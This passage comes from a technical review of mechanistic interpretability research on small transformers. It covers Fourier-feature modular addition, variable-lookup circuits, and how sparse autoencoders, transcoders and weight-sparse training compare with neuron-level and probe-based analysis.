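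The strongest test isolates the addition. The researchers added the OV outputs for two numbers and passed the sum through the MLP and the output matrix, without the rest of the network. This subnetwork gave the right answer for all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%). Because the test bypasses the attention pattern, it shows that these parts can add, but not that the heads fetch the right numbers. The attention maps and matching scores are the evidence for that, and a model with one head per layer has few other ways to get the numbers to the MLP.

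### Adding on a circle

An MLP can add modulo 59 by treating the numbers as positions on a circle. If n corresponds to the angle ωn, where ω is 2πk/59 for a whole number k, then going past 58 brings the angle back to where it started. Exoo and colleagues found that a neuron's input has the form

$$h(n,m) = \cos(\omega n + \alpha) + \cos(\omega m + \beta).$$

These cosines are called Fourier features, and k is the neuron's frequency. The input is still just one term for n plus another for m. The neuron's non-linearity has to combine them. Squaring is the easiest case to follow:

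$$(\cos u + \cos v)^2 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2u + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2v + \cos(u+v) + \cos(u-v).$$

If u and v are the angles of the first and second numbers, the term cos(u+v) depends only on their sum, and the remaining terms are noise. The output weights can compare cos(u+v) with the angle of every possible answer, and the comparison is highest at the right one.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how the noise cancels in a network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention that adds numbers modulo 23. Each trained neuron has one frequency, and its output cosine is shifted twice as far as its input cosine. Neurons with the same frequency have shifts spread almost evenly around the circle, so their noise terms point in different directions and cancel when the network adds the neurons' outputs. The useful term remains because it points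 the same way in all of them.

Some noise remains even if the shifts are perfectly even. He and colleagues proved that, with squaring neurons, the logit for a candidate answer j to x + y modulo p is proportional to

$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[\,j = x+y\,] + \frac{p}{4}\,[\,j = 2x\,] + \frac{p}{4}\,[\,j = 2y\,],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 17 + 19 modulo 59, this gives 28.5 for the right answer, 36. It also gives 13.75 for 34 and 38, which are twice 17 and twice 19, and −1 for everything else. The right answer wins clearly, and larger weights make the model more confident in it.

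Real networks of this kind use ReLU, but squaring can replace it. He and colleagues trained their network with ReLU, then substituted other functions without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares or absolute values, but fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 possible answers, with cubes or no non-linearity. The network depends on the part of the function that treats positive and negative inputs alike. ReLU has such a part because it equals x/2 + |x|/2.

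The model of Exoo and colleagues probably combines its neurons in the same way, but they checked less of the process. They report that the neurons' inputs closely match the predicted cosines and illustrate this with one neuron of frequency 11. Our evidence for the voting comes from the simpler network. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives some further support by reporting that, in transformers trained on modular addition, a sum of two cosines of equal frequency best describes neurons in the first MLP. Some of these neurons also respond to a term that already depends on the sum of the numbers, so attention can do a little of the combining before the MLP.

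These features depend on each number token always having the same value. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed that regularity in *In-Context Algebra* by letting a symbol stand for different elements in different prompts, so a model couldn't just look up the symbol's angle. Transformers still reached nearly perfect accuracy using other methods. They copied the answer from a fact with the same inputs in reverse order, recognised the element that leaves others unchanged (as 0 does in addition), and ruled out answers by keeping track of which elements belong together.

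### Held-out sums and the order of learning

Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1+3 was withheld, c+3 was too whenever c was 1. During training, they also kept certain variables off one side of the sum. The trained model correctly solved 99.4% of problems with withheld pairs and 99.6% of problems with variables on the side they had been kept off.

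The circuit explains why both tests succeed. Addition on a circle works for pairs the model hasn't seen, and a record of a variable can match whichever side the variable was on. But generalising this way requires enough varied training data. In further runs, the model had to see at least roughly a quarter of all number pairs to generalise to the rest, and problems with two variables had to be at least about a fifth as common as problems with none.

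In the first 5,000 steps, the model mastered sums of two given numbers, while its variable lookup was only beginning to form. Accuracy on sums with variables jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400. Over the same steps, the equals sign started attending to both operands, and the second layer's scores for matching variables became much higher than its other scores.

Until about step 14,500, the model still failed completely on two-variable sums with b on the right. The equals sign attended less to b than to other variables in the first layer, so it had only a weak record of b to match in the second. Over the next 1,500 steps, attention to b and accuracy rose together. We'd expect this if the second lookup depends on the first, although the researchers only observed the change and didn't cause it. The paper is also inconsistent about b. Its description of the training data says that b can't appear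 on the left of the sum, but its analysis of this failure says that training lacked examples with b on the right.

Learning to add helps a model learn to look up variables. Once the MLP can add, paying slightly more attention to the 17 in b=17 makes the correct answer, 36, more likely, so training rewards the right lookup even without labels for it. Exoo and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model in which addition and the first layer already work. In that model, a single training step on one-variable sums teaches the second layer to match records of the same variable. The proof assumes many more numbers and positions than variables. The real model has 59 numbers but only 16 positions for 12 variables, so the theorem suggests how the model learned lookup but doesn't prove it.

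The mechanistic analysis covers one training run. A second run showed the same jumps in accuracy at different times, and its late weakness was with the variable k on the left. This suggests that the two runs learned in the same order, but it doesn't show that their final circuits are the same.

A model with a different design divided the computation in a similar way. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, trained a transformer that applies the same two layers repeatedly. Its problems define variables by formulas over other variables, with arithmetic modulo 23. For a sum of three variables, separate groups of heads in the first layer copy the three names to the position where the result belongs. Heads in the second layer use the names to fetch the values, and the last MLP adds them using Fourier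 features.

To find the groups, the researchers changed one variable at a time and measured how much each head's output varied. They also found that the first-layer heads amplify the name part of an embedding about three times as much as its other parts. However, the model had separate embeddings for names and values from the start, and its training supervised every intermediate result. Exoo and colleagues' model learned to fetch and add when trained only on final answers, so it is better evidence that ordinary training can produce this arrangement.

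### What "addressable memory" means here

Wu and colleagues say their model uses the residual stream as addressable memory. In a computer, an address is the number of a storage location that the processor can read or write. In these transformers, each assignment leaves a name and a value in the vector at one token position, and a later head finds that position by matching the name and copies the value. Because the lookup is by content, the assignment's position in the prompt doesn't have to be known in advance.

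A more ambitious version of the comparison puts the whole memory in one vector. *Attention as Binding* (2025) writes the state of a program as

$$\mathbf{e} = \sum_{v} \mathbf{var}_v \otimes \mathbf{val}_v,$$

where ⊗ combines a name vector and a value vector into a larger one, and the sum runs over all variables. Attention would then extract the value that belongs to a given name. If the name vectors are distinct enough, a linear probe could recover every value from such a sum. The failed probes of Wu and colleagues therefore count against it. Their model seems to store separate records at separate positions, which is less like this formula and more like a list that attention can search.

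The evidence for a binding subspace, a small set of directions devoted to linking names with values, is weaker in large models. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, looked for one in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a pretrained model for code. They used a probe to select the 30 dimensions that best predict a variable's name, and a two-dimensional plot of those dimensions showed a distinct cluster for each letter. But they took the activations at the variable's own token, which would identify the letter even if the model had never linked it to a value. Without a swap like the one Wu and colleagues did, the clusters show only that the model represents names.

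Zhao and Du also describe a head that fits poorly with lookup by name. Its combined query-key matrix has an effective rank of 1.19, so a single component dominates it. With exactly one component, each score is one number from the query times one number from the key. One key then gets the highest score for every query with a positive number, and another key does for every query with a negative number. Such a head can distinguish a use of a variable from a definition, but it can't match 26 names. In the model of Exoo and colleagues, each of 12 variables has a higher matching score with itself, and this pattern needs many components. The smaller components of the Qwen head may do some matching, but its low rank isn't evidence that they do.

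Zhao and Du show that some heads matter for resolving variables. When they disabled the eight heads that attend most strongly from a variable's use to its definition, Qwen's accuracy at filling in a missing variable in Python code fell from 89.0% to 85.3%. Disabling eight random heads reduced it only to 88.2%. This supports a role for the heads but provides little evidence about the directions in which they read and write.

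If a program says b=8 and later b=3, a computer replaces the old value in memory. The small transformers can't do this, because causal masking prevents a later line from changing the vector at an earlier one. The model would have to keep both values and learn to use the more recent one. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Exoo and colleagues report testing this.

Each lookup also takes a layer, whereas a computer can follow any number of references. Altabaa and colleagues avoid this limit by reusing their model's layers, but small errors then become a problem because a head returns a weighted average of vectors rather than an exact stored value. Their most reliable models convert the intermediate results to discrete symbols after each pass and embed them again. Without that step, accuracy slowly fell as the problems grew larger than those in training, which the researchers attribute to noise building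 up in the vectors.

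## Whether sparse autoencoders reveal more than heads and patching

Wu and colleagues found separate directions for names and numbers in their variable-binding model, but they had to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so a researcher can train one on a model's activations and inspect its latents, which may include a variable nobody had thought of. Latents might also separate two functions that share a head, which patching the whole head can't do.

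### Rewriting an activation as a few latents

For an activation a, such as the residual stream at one position or the output of one head, a standard SAE computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of f are the activations of the latents. Each latent has a direction, which is its column of W<sub>dec</sub>. The reconstruction â is a fixed vector plus every latent's direction multiplied by its activation. There are normally far more latents than dimensions in a. Training minimises

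$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1,$$

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps most latents at zero for any given input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, require every direction to have length 1, since an SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by using tiny activations and long directions. Top-K SAEs drop the penalty and simply limit the number of active latents to k.

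A sparse autoencoder trained with a penalty on the sum of its latent activations may not learn the parts the model uses. Suppose every activation in the model is the sum of one entity direction and one relation direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. Two latents, one for each direction, can describe the sum at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points along the diagonal describes it just as well at a penalty of √2, about 1.41. If there are enough latents to give every combination its own, the penalty is therefore lower for learning the combinations than for learning the underlying parts. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* examines this problem in a model with two hidden dimensions.

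### Building a circuit from latents

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for building circuits from latents and tests it on Pythia-70M, a pretrained model with 70 million parameters. The model had to choose between singular and plural verbs. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the verb must agree with "athlete". The counterfactual prompt replaces "athlete" with "athletes".

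They first chose the sites, which were the output of every attention layer, the output of every MLP, and the residual stream after every layer. At each site they trained an SAE with 64 latents per dimension. An SAE never reproduces its input exactly, so they wrote each activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon,$$

where v<sub>i</sub> is the direction of latent i, b is a fixed vector, and ε is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. They kept ε in the circuit as a node of its own. Otherwise they would have been studying an approximation of the model, and ε made up 1–15% of the variance.

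The next step is to score each latent by its effect on the output. Patching them one at a time is usually out of the question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used one SAE per layer on Gemma-2-2B, which has 234 attention heads and MLPs, and this gave 425,984 latents. Only a latent whose activation differs between the two prompts can have an effect, but that still left between 10,700 and 31,100 per example. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effects from gradients. If m is the output measure, the estimated effect of patching an activation is

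$$\nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

If a latent's activation would fall from 3 to 0 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimate is −1.5. One backward pass provides the gradients for all latents. The estimate assumes that m changes linearly with the activation, so the researchers improved its accuracy by averaging the gradient over ten points between the two activations. They scored the connections between latents in a similar way and kept the nodes and connections with large effects.

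Finally, they tested the circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average value. If C is the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with every node fixed, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the latents alone weren't enough. To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left, but its faithfulness was only 0.21.

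In a logic model with nine heads, a researcher can find out which heads matter by patching all nine, so sparse autoencoders aren't needed for that. Their latents are worth studying there only if they reveal something about what a head's output contains.

### An additive address in a two-layer model

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) warned in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that SAEs might do badly when a model has to represent relations. A model that reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London" must represent who lives where, as well as the two people and the two cities. Depending on how the model combines its representations of people and cities, an SAE could produce several "echo" latents for one concept or altogether miss important information, which they call "dark matter".

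*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tests this worry on a model small enough to understand by other means. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one member of the team, gives most of the details. The model has two layers with two heads each and no MLPs. Each prompt contains five to eight facts, each made up of an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma, as in `Alice lives-in Paris ,`. The query `lives-in Alice ?` should produce Paris. The researchers put the relation first in the query so that the model couldn't solve the task by continuing a repeated sequence. After training on 16 million examples, the model answered every test question correctly.

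The first layer collects each fact at its comma. One head brings the address (the entity and relation), and the other brings the payload. Linear probes on the address head's output identified the entity, the relation and the pair with 100% accuracy, but never the payload. Probes on the other head's output identified the payload with 100% accuracy. Before this layer, a probe at the comma identified the payload only about 1% of the time, which is chance for 100 classes.

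The researchers then asked how the address represents a pair. The model could have learned an unrelated vector for each of the 1,000 pairs, or it could build the vectors from parts:

$$\text{address}(e, r) \approx \mu + u_e + v_r.$$

Here μ is the same for every pair, u<sub>e</sub> depends only on the entity and v<sub>r</sub> only on the relation. They averaged the address head's output over all occurrences of each pair and fitted this formula to the 1,000 averages. It explained 99.8% of the variance between pairs, and the worst prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.9921 with the actual vector.

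The architecture makes this result likely. A first-layer head outputs a weighted average of vectors that each come from a single token, so if the weights hardly change from pair to pair, the output is a sum with one term per token. A model with an MLP between the layers could build a less regular address.

The second layer also needs only a sum. Its heads compare the query at the question mark with the address at every comma, and a matching entity and a matching relation each raise the score. Suppose each match adds one point and the query is `lives-in Alice ?`. "Alice lives in Paris" gets two points, while "Alice works in Rome" and "Bob lives in London" get one each. In the real model, the correct comma had the highest score in every test prompt, and in both heads its average lead over the next-highest score was more than 100 before the scaling that softmax attention normally applies.

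To test whether the address controls retrieval, the researchers wrote a query-matching address at a distractor's comma and left the distractor's payload unchanged. With two facts at the same address, the model favored neither. When the researchers also corrupted the original address, the model predicted the distractor. The logit difference (distractor minus target) went from −24.46 to +24.49.

### What the SAEs recovered

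The team trained SAEs on activations at the commas, taken from the output of the address head and from the residual stream after the first layer, where the address and the payload are mixed. Each SAE had 1,024 latents, of which eight could be active on average. The SAEs explained about 99.9% of the variance in the head output and 99.7% in the residual stream. According to the workshop abstract, the model kept its full accuracy when it ran on the reconstructions.

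To see whether individual latents matched the variables in the circuit, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of a latent's active cases that belong to the class in question, and recall is the share of the class for which the latent is active:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose 80 facts are about Alice, and a latent is active for 100 facts, 60 of them about Alice. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75, and its F1 score is 0.67. A latent scores 1 only if it is active for every fact about Alice and no others. For each entity, the researchers took the latent with the highest F1 score, and they averaged these scores over all entities. They did the same for relations, payloads and pairs.

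| Site | Variable | Mean best F1 | Accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address head | Entity | 0.585 | 100% |
| Address head | Relation | 0.778 | 100% |
| Residual stream | Payload | 0.958 | 100% |
| Residual stream | Entity–relation pair | 0.195 | 100% |

The last two columns measure different things. A probe learns from labels and can combine every dimension of the activation, while the F1 score is computed for one latent at a time and depends only on whether that latent is on or off. A probe trained on all the latents together would probably identify the address too, since the reconstruction is nearly exact and is a linear function of the latents. The low scores therefore mean that the information is spread over several latents, which is a problem for anyone hoping to identify the circuit from individual SAE latents.

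### Whether a missing pair latent is a failure

The workshop abstract emphasises that the SAEs did not recover the joint address as clean individual latents. But an SAE that correctly described an additive address wouldn't have such latents. *Investigating Relational Composition* mentions 1,000 pairs and 100 possible payloads. If there are also 100 possible first entities, there must be ten relations, so 110 latents, one for each entity and one for each relation, would be enough to build every address.

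The Alice latent in such an SAE would be active for all ten pairs that contain Alice. If all pairs are equally common, it would detect "Alice, lives-in" with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, which gives an F1 score of 0.18. The "lives-in" latent would do worse because it would be active for 100 pairs. The table compares this SAE with one that has a latent for every pair and with the scores the researchers obtained.

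| SAE | Entity | Relation | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, one latent per entity or relation | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Ideal, one latent per pair | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Trained on the address head | 0.585 | 0.778 | – |
| Trained on the residual stream | – | – | 0.195 |

The score of 0.195 for pairs is almost exactly what a perfect SAE of the first type would get, so it isn't evidence that the SAE missed anything. The probe's success with pairs also doesn't imply that the model has a separate direction for each pair. A linear probe can add a score for the entity to a score for the relation, and the correct pair will have the highest total.

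The scores for entities and relations are stronger evidence against the SAE. They are well above what pair latents would get, so the SAE partly recovered the right parts, but it should have done much better. A latent would get an entity score of 0.585 if it were active for every fact about Alice but 59% of its activity were for other entities. The SAE had nine times as many latents as it needed and could use eight at once to represent two things. Its reconstruction was almost perfect, and the additive formula explains nearly all the variation, so the entities and relations were there to find.

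The high limit on active latents may be part of the explanation. With eight active latents for two variables, an SAE can spread an entity over several latents without penalty. Top-K training also doesn't penalize weak activations, and the F1 score counts them the same as strong ones. Makelov and colleagues set the limit to three in a task with three variables. The additive study describes only SAEs with a limit of eight, so we don't know whether a limit of two would have produced clean latents for entities and relations.

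The encoder could also be at fault. An SAE computes its latents in a single step, with the same weights for every input. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* argues that this makes it worse at finding the underlying factors than older methods that search for the best sparse description of each activation separately. This would matter here if the entity vectors overlap, because a latent for Alice might then also respond to similar entities. If the payload vectors are larger than the address vectors, that might explain the payload's much better score in the residual stream, since Makelov and colleagues noticed that SAEs tend to learn features of larger magnitude.

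Full accuracy on the reconstructions doesn't show whether the latents are good. Both ideal SAEs in the table would reconstruct the addresses almost perfectly, but only one splits an address into the parts the model uses. A better test would be to change the latents for Alice into those for Bob and see whether the model retrieves Bob's fact. So far, the SAEs in the additive study have recovered parts of an already known circuit, less clearly than the probes had. The study is a weak example of dark matter, as *Investigating Relational Composition* also acknowledges.

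### Order coded by size

The F1 score also doesn't capture information in how strongly a latent activates. *Order by Scale* reports an attention-only transformer that stores the order of two items in the relative weights of their vectors. For "A B" the combined vector might be 0.7a + 0.3b, and for "B A" it might be 0.3a + 0.7b (the numbers are illustrative). An SAE with one latent for a and one for b would activate both in either case. Anyone who recorded only which latents were active would wrongly conclude that the SAE had lost the order, which is still in the relative sizes of the two activations.

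*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on this kind of model and found latents whose activation size tracks the order of the items. In one SAE, one latent's activation had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. When the researchers scaled the latent up or down, the model swapped the two items in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the latent was active.

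This is better evidence than the F1 scores in the additive study because it comes from an intervention. It also shows that an unsupervised method can isolate a relation in one latent. It is less clear how much this adds to head-level analysis. The latent tracks a difference between two attention weights, which a researcher can read directly from the model, and earlier work had already established that this model represents order by size.

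The additive address doesn't work this way, because each entity and relation contributes a vector of nearly constant size. Graded activations might still explain some of the low F1 scores there. If a latent is strongly active for Alice and weakly active for six other entities, counting it as active only above a threshold would greatly improve its score.

### SAE latents against neurons and supervised directions

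The most favourable comparison for SAEs comes from a circuit that researchers had already worked out in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". The circuit's heads detect the repeated name and its position, then suppress that name so that later heads copy the other one. Makelov and colleagues described activations in this circuit as an average plus three vectors, one for each name and one for the order of the names, which is the same form as the additive address. They computed the vectors by averaging over prompts with known names, which gives a supervised dictionary to compare SAEs against.

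The main test was to edit an activation and check whether the model's output matched the output from patching in the real activation. With the supervised dictionary, changing the answer from John to Mary meant subtracting one vector and adding another. With an SAE, it meant removing one latent and adding another. Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Top-K SAEs were competitive with it, as were gated SAEs to a lesser extent.

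Top-K SAEs did best when the researchers chose latents by how close the edit came to the target activation, rather than by their F1 scores for the names. A latent's F1 score is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful it is for editing, and the SAEs in the additive study might have looked better in an editing test. The good results came from SAEs trained on this one task. Among standard SAEs, those trained on general text did worse than those trained on the task.

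*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares SAEs with several alternatives on larger models. One of its tasks is close to dereferencing. The prompt states that a box is brown, asks for its colour, and lists four colours labelled A to D. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then fetches the letter at that position. To test whether a set of features represents the position, the researchers replace those features with their values from another prompt. If the answer in that prompt is in second place, the model should now give the second letter in the original prompt. The score is how often the output matches this prediction.

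The strongest method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the directions for a variable by training on such replacements. For the unsupervised methods, the researchers kept the features fixed and trained only a mask that selects which ones to replace. These features were SAE latents, principal components and the individual dimensions of the vector, which the researchers call neurons. The table gives the average score over layers in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

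| Features replaced | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer position, Llama-3.1 | Carried digit in addition, Llama-3.1 | Country of a city, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Plain dimensions | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| SAE latents | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
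| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

SAE latents do worse in all four columns than the plain dimensions they were supposed to improve on. For the answer position, their best layer scores lower than the best layer for replacing the whole vector. Latents come out about a point ahead in a few cases elsewhere in the benchmark, but Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons.

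The benchmark puts SAEs at a disadvantage in two ways. It used publicly available SAEs trained on general text, the type that did worse in Makelov and colleagues' comparison. It also starts from a variable the researchers have already named, so it doesn't measure the ability to find one they haven't. The first disadvantage would disappear for a small transformer trained on a single puzzle, because researchers could easily train the SAE on the same puzzle.

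Later comparisons haven't restored the case for SAEs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest that invited other teams to beat the benchmark's results. It reports that methods using non-linear functions in training were much better at locating variables. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the verb task on which sparse latents had needed far fewer nodes than neurons, and argues that earlier work had used the wrong neurons.

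The earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP's output. The MLP's last matrix mixes its neurons together, so there is no reason to expect a single output coordinate to have a clear role. The non-linear function before that matrix acts on each neuron separately. When Arora and colleagues used the values just after this function in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from output coordinates. With a better gradient-based method of scoring neurons, circuits of around 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful, and the gap between neurons and SAE latents closed. Part of the difference from the earlier result may come from the model, since Llama's gated MLPs could make its neurons sparser than Pythia's.

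Arora and colleagues also studied a two-hop question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had used cross-layer transcoders, a relative of SAEs, to study such questions in another model, and had found groups of features for steps such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons, and the 23 they picked out for their clear descriptions fell into the same six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, and intervening on five of the six groups could change its top answer. Sparse features weren't needed to see these steps, though the earlier work surely helped by using them to identify the groups.

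### Transcoders, where MLPs do the work

An SAE describes what a vector contains. A transcoder describes how an MLP turns one vector into another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where x is the input to the MLP. The equations are nearly the same as for an SAE, but the training target is the MLP's output:

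$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

A transcoder is a wider MLP that does approximately the same job as the original MLP with few active latents, and a researcher can replace the original with it.

This makes it possible to state general rules about how latents affect each other. Suppose an SAE latent before an MLP responds to Polish surnames, and patching shows that it activates some latent after the MLP. The patch applies to one prompt. On another prompt, different neurons may be active, and the same surname latent might have no effect. With transcoders, the direct contribution of latent i in one layer to latent j in a later one is

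$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j),$$

where d<sub>i</sub> is the direction that latent i writes and e<sub>j</sub> is the direction that latent j reads. Only z<sub>i</sub> depends on the prompt. The product d<sub>i</sub> · e<sub>j</sub> comes from the weights alone, so it holds for every input.

Transcoders provide this clarity without making latents harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which came from which, and found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's.

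For lookups, the method has a serious gap. Dunefsky and colleagues extend the formula to attention heads, but they take the attention weights as given and trace only what the head copies. Arora and colleagues also hold attention weights fixed when they compute their scores. In the additive model, the essential step is matching the query to one address and not the others. With attention fixed, the method can show that the payload moved from the right comma but can't explain why the head attended there.

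Transcoders should do better where MLPs carry out the computation. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small assigns more probability to two-digit endings above 11. Hanna and colleagues had traced this to MLP neurons that raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones, depending on the starting year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a cross-layer transcoder to the same task. Each of the transcoder's latents reads the MLP input at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

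The transcoder had 589,824 latents, of which about 79 were active at a time. Many of the latents with the largest effects seemed to concern larger numbers, and some responded to prices and percentages as well as years. There were also latents for odd and even numbers, which nobody had expected, so the sparse features did reveal something new. But the comparison between years looked different in the latents than in the neurons. One of the most influential latents promoted numbers above 60 with little regard to the starting year, so it would support 62 as an ending even for a war that began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14.

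The difference may arise because Goodfire selected the latents using a single prompt with the year 1711. We'd expect latents chosen this way to specialise in years around 11, and a full set might together perform a proper comparison. It's also possible that the transcoder does the task in its own way, since its training compares only outputs and two networks can produce the same outputs by different methods.

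Most of the small models in this field have little or no MLP computation for a transcoder to decompose. The three-layer logic model and the additive model have no MLPs, and the two-hop model hardly uses its own. The better candidates are the 2-SAT solver and the model that looks up numbers and adds them. In the 2-SAT solver, a transcoder might separate the assignments that some neurons test together, and so explain the odd exceptions in Palumbo and colleagues' descriptions. Addition would be harder because the neurons there follow smooth waves around a circle. A transcoder is designed to keep few latents active, so it might cut each wave into short pieces, such as "numbers near 17", and hide the simple pattern that Exoo and colleagues found.

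### No sparse-feature circuit for logic or dereferencing

Nobody appears to have published an SAE circuit for a small transformer that does propositional logic or dereferences variables. The closest work on small models is *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), which trained SAEs on transformers that had learned artificial grammars. Some latents corresponded to features of the grammar, but changing them did not have the intended effect on the output. Results also depended heavily on the SAE's setup. Latents had predictable effects only after the researchers modified the training objective to take causal effects into account.

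*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) uses a method for larger models that would be unsuitable for studying binding. It averages GPT-2 Medium's residual stream over all positions in each reasoning prompt, trains an SAE with 256 latents on the averages, and looks for causal links between the latents. In the small models, each fact or assignment has its own position, so averaging would mix up which name goes with which value. If b is 8 and q is 3, the average contains both names and both numbers, just as it would if b were 3 and q were 8.

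Another approach is to train some of the SAE's latents on labels. *AlignSAE* (2025) adds one labelled latent for each relation a question might involve and trains these latents to identify the relation, while 10,000 to 100,000 ordinary latents describe the rest of the activation. The labelled latents would fix the problem of a relation spread over several latents, but the researcher has to name the relations first, as with a probe, so *AlignSAE* loses the main advantage of SAEs for those variables. The ordinary latents could still contain something unexpected. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) avoids using an SAE by training the model itself with mostly zero weights.

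For variable binding, an SAE would have to improve on Wu and colleagues' supervised classifiers, which already provided a finer unit than a head. Head 8.3 of their model takes part in two hops, but an SAE trained on its output might have the same latents for both, because the head seems to carry the same kind of content each time. To separate the hops, a researcher would then need to train SAEs on the vectors that supply the head's queries and keys.

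## Training the model itself to be sparse

A sparse autoencoder describes a trained model's activations in new units, and researchers then have to show that the model uses those units. They could skip that step if they could interpret the model's own neurons and channels (a channel is one coordinate of a vector, such as the residual stream or a head's query). They usually can't in an ordinary, dense transformer, because almost every weight is nonzero. Each MLP neuron therefore reads from and writes to almost every residual channel, and a single concept can occupy hundreds of channels.

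In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with most of their weights forced to zero. This discourages a model from spreading a concept over many channels, because it has few connections to spread it with.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models resemble GPT-2 and typically have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. They are trained to predict the next token of Python code. After every training update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so a weight can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. The number of weights kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of training, until about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron normally keeps at least four nonzero weights, whereas a neuron in a dense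 model of this width has 2,048 inputs.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. Their nodes are much smaller than heads. A node is one MLP neuron, one channel of a head's query, key or value, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

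To find the circuit, they gave every node a switch that applies to all prompts and all token positions. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation over the training data. The switches are learned by minimising

$$\text{task loss} + c \times (\text{number of nodes left on}),$$

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the search substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. The target was usually a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

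### A set or a string

One of the tasks is close to dereferencing. A prompt might look like this:

```python
current = set()
for item in items:
    current
```

The next token should be `.add`, because `current` is a set. If the first line were `current = ""`, `current` would be a string and the next token should be `+=`. The model has to retain the variable's type until the name appears again.

The `current` on the first line can't store the type, because causal masking prevents it from reading the `set()` to its right. The name has to move to the type instead:

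| Head | Reads from | Writes to | What it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 73, layer 4 | `current` on the first line | `set()` | The name |
| Head 26, layer 6 | `set()`, which now also holds the name | The final `current` | The type |

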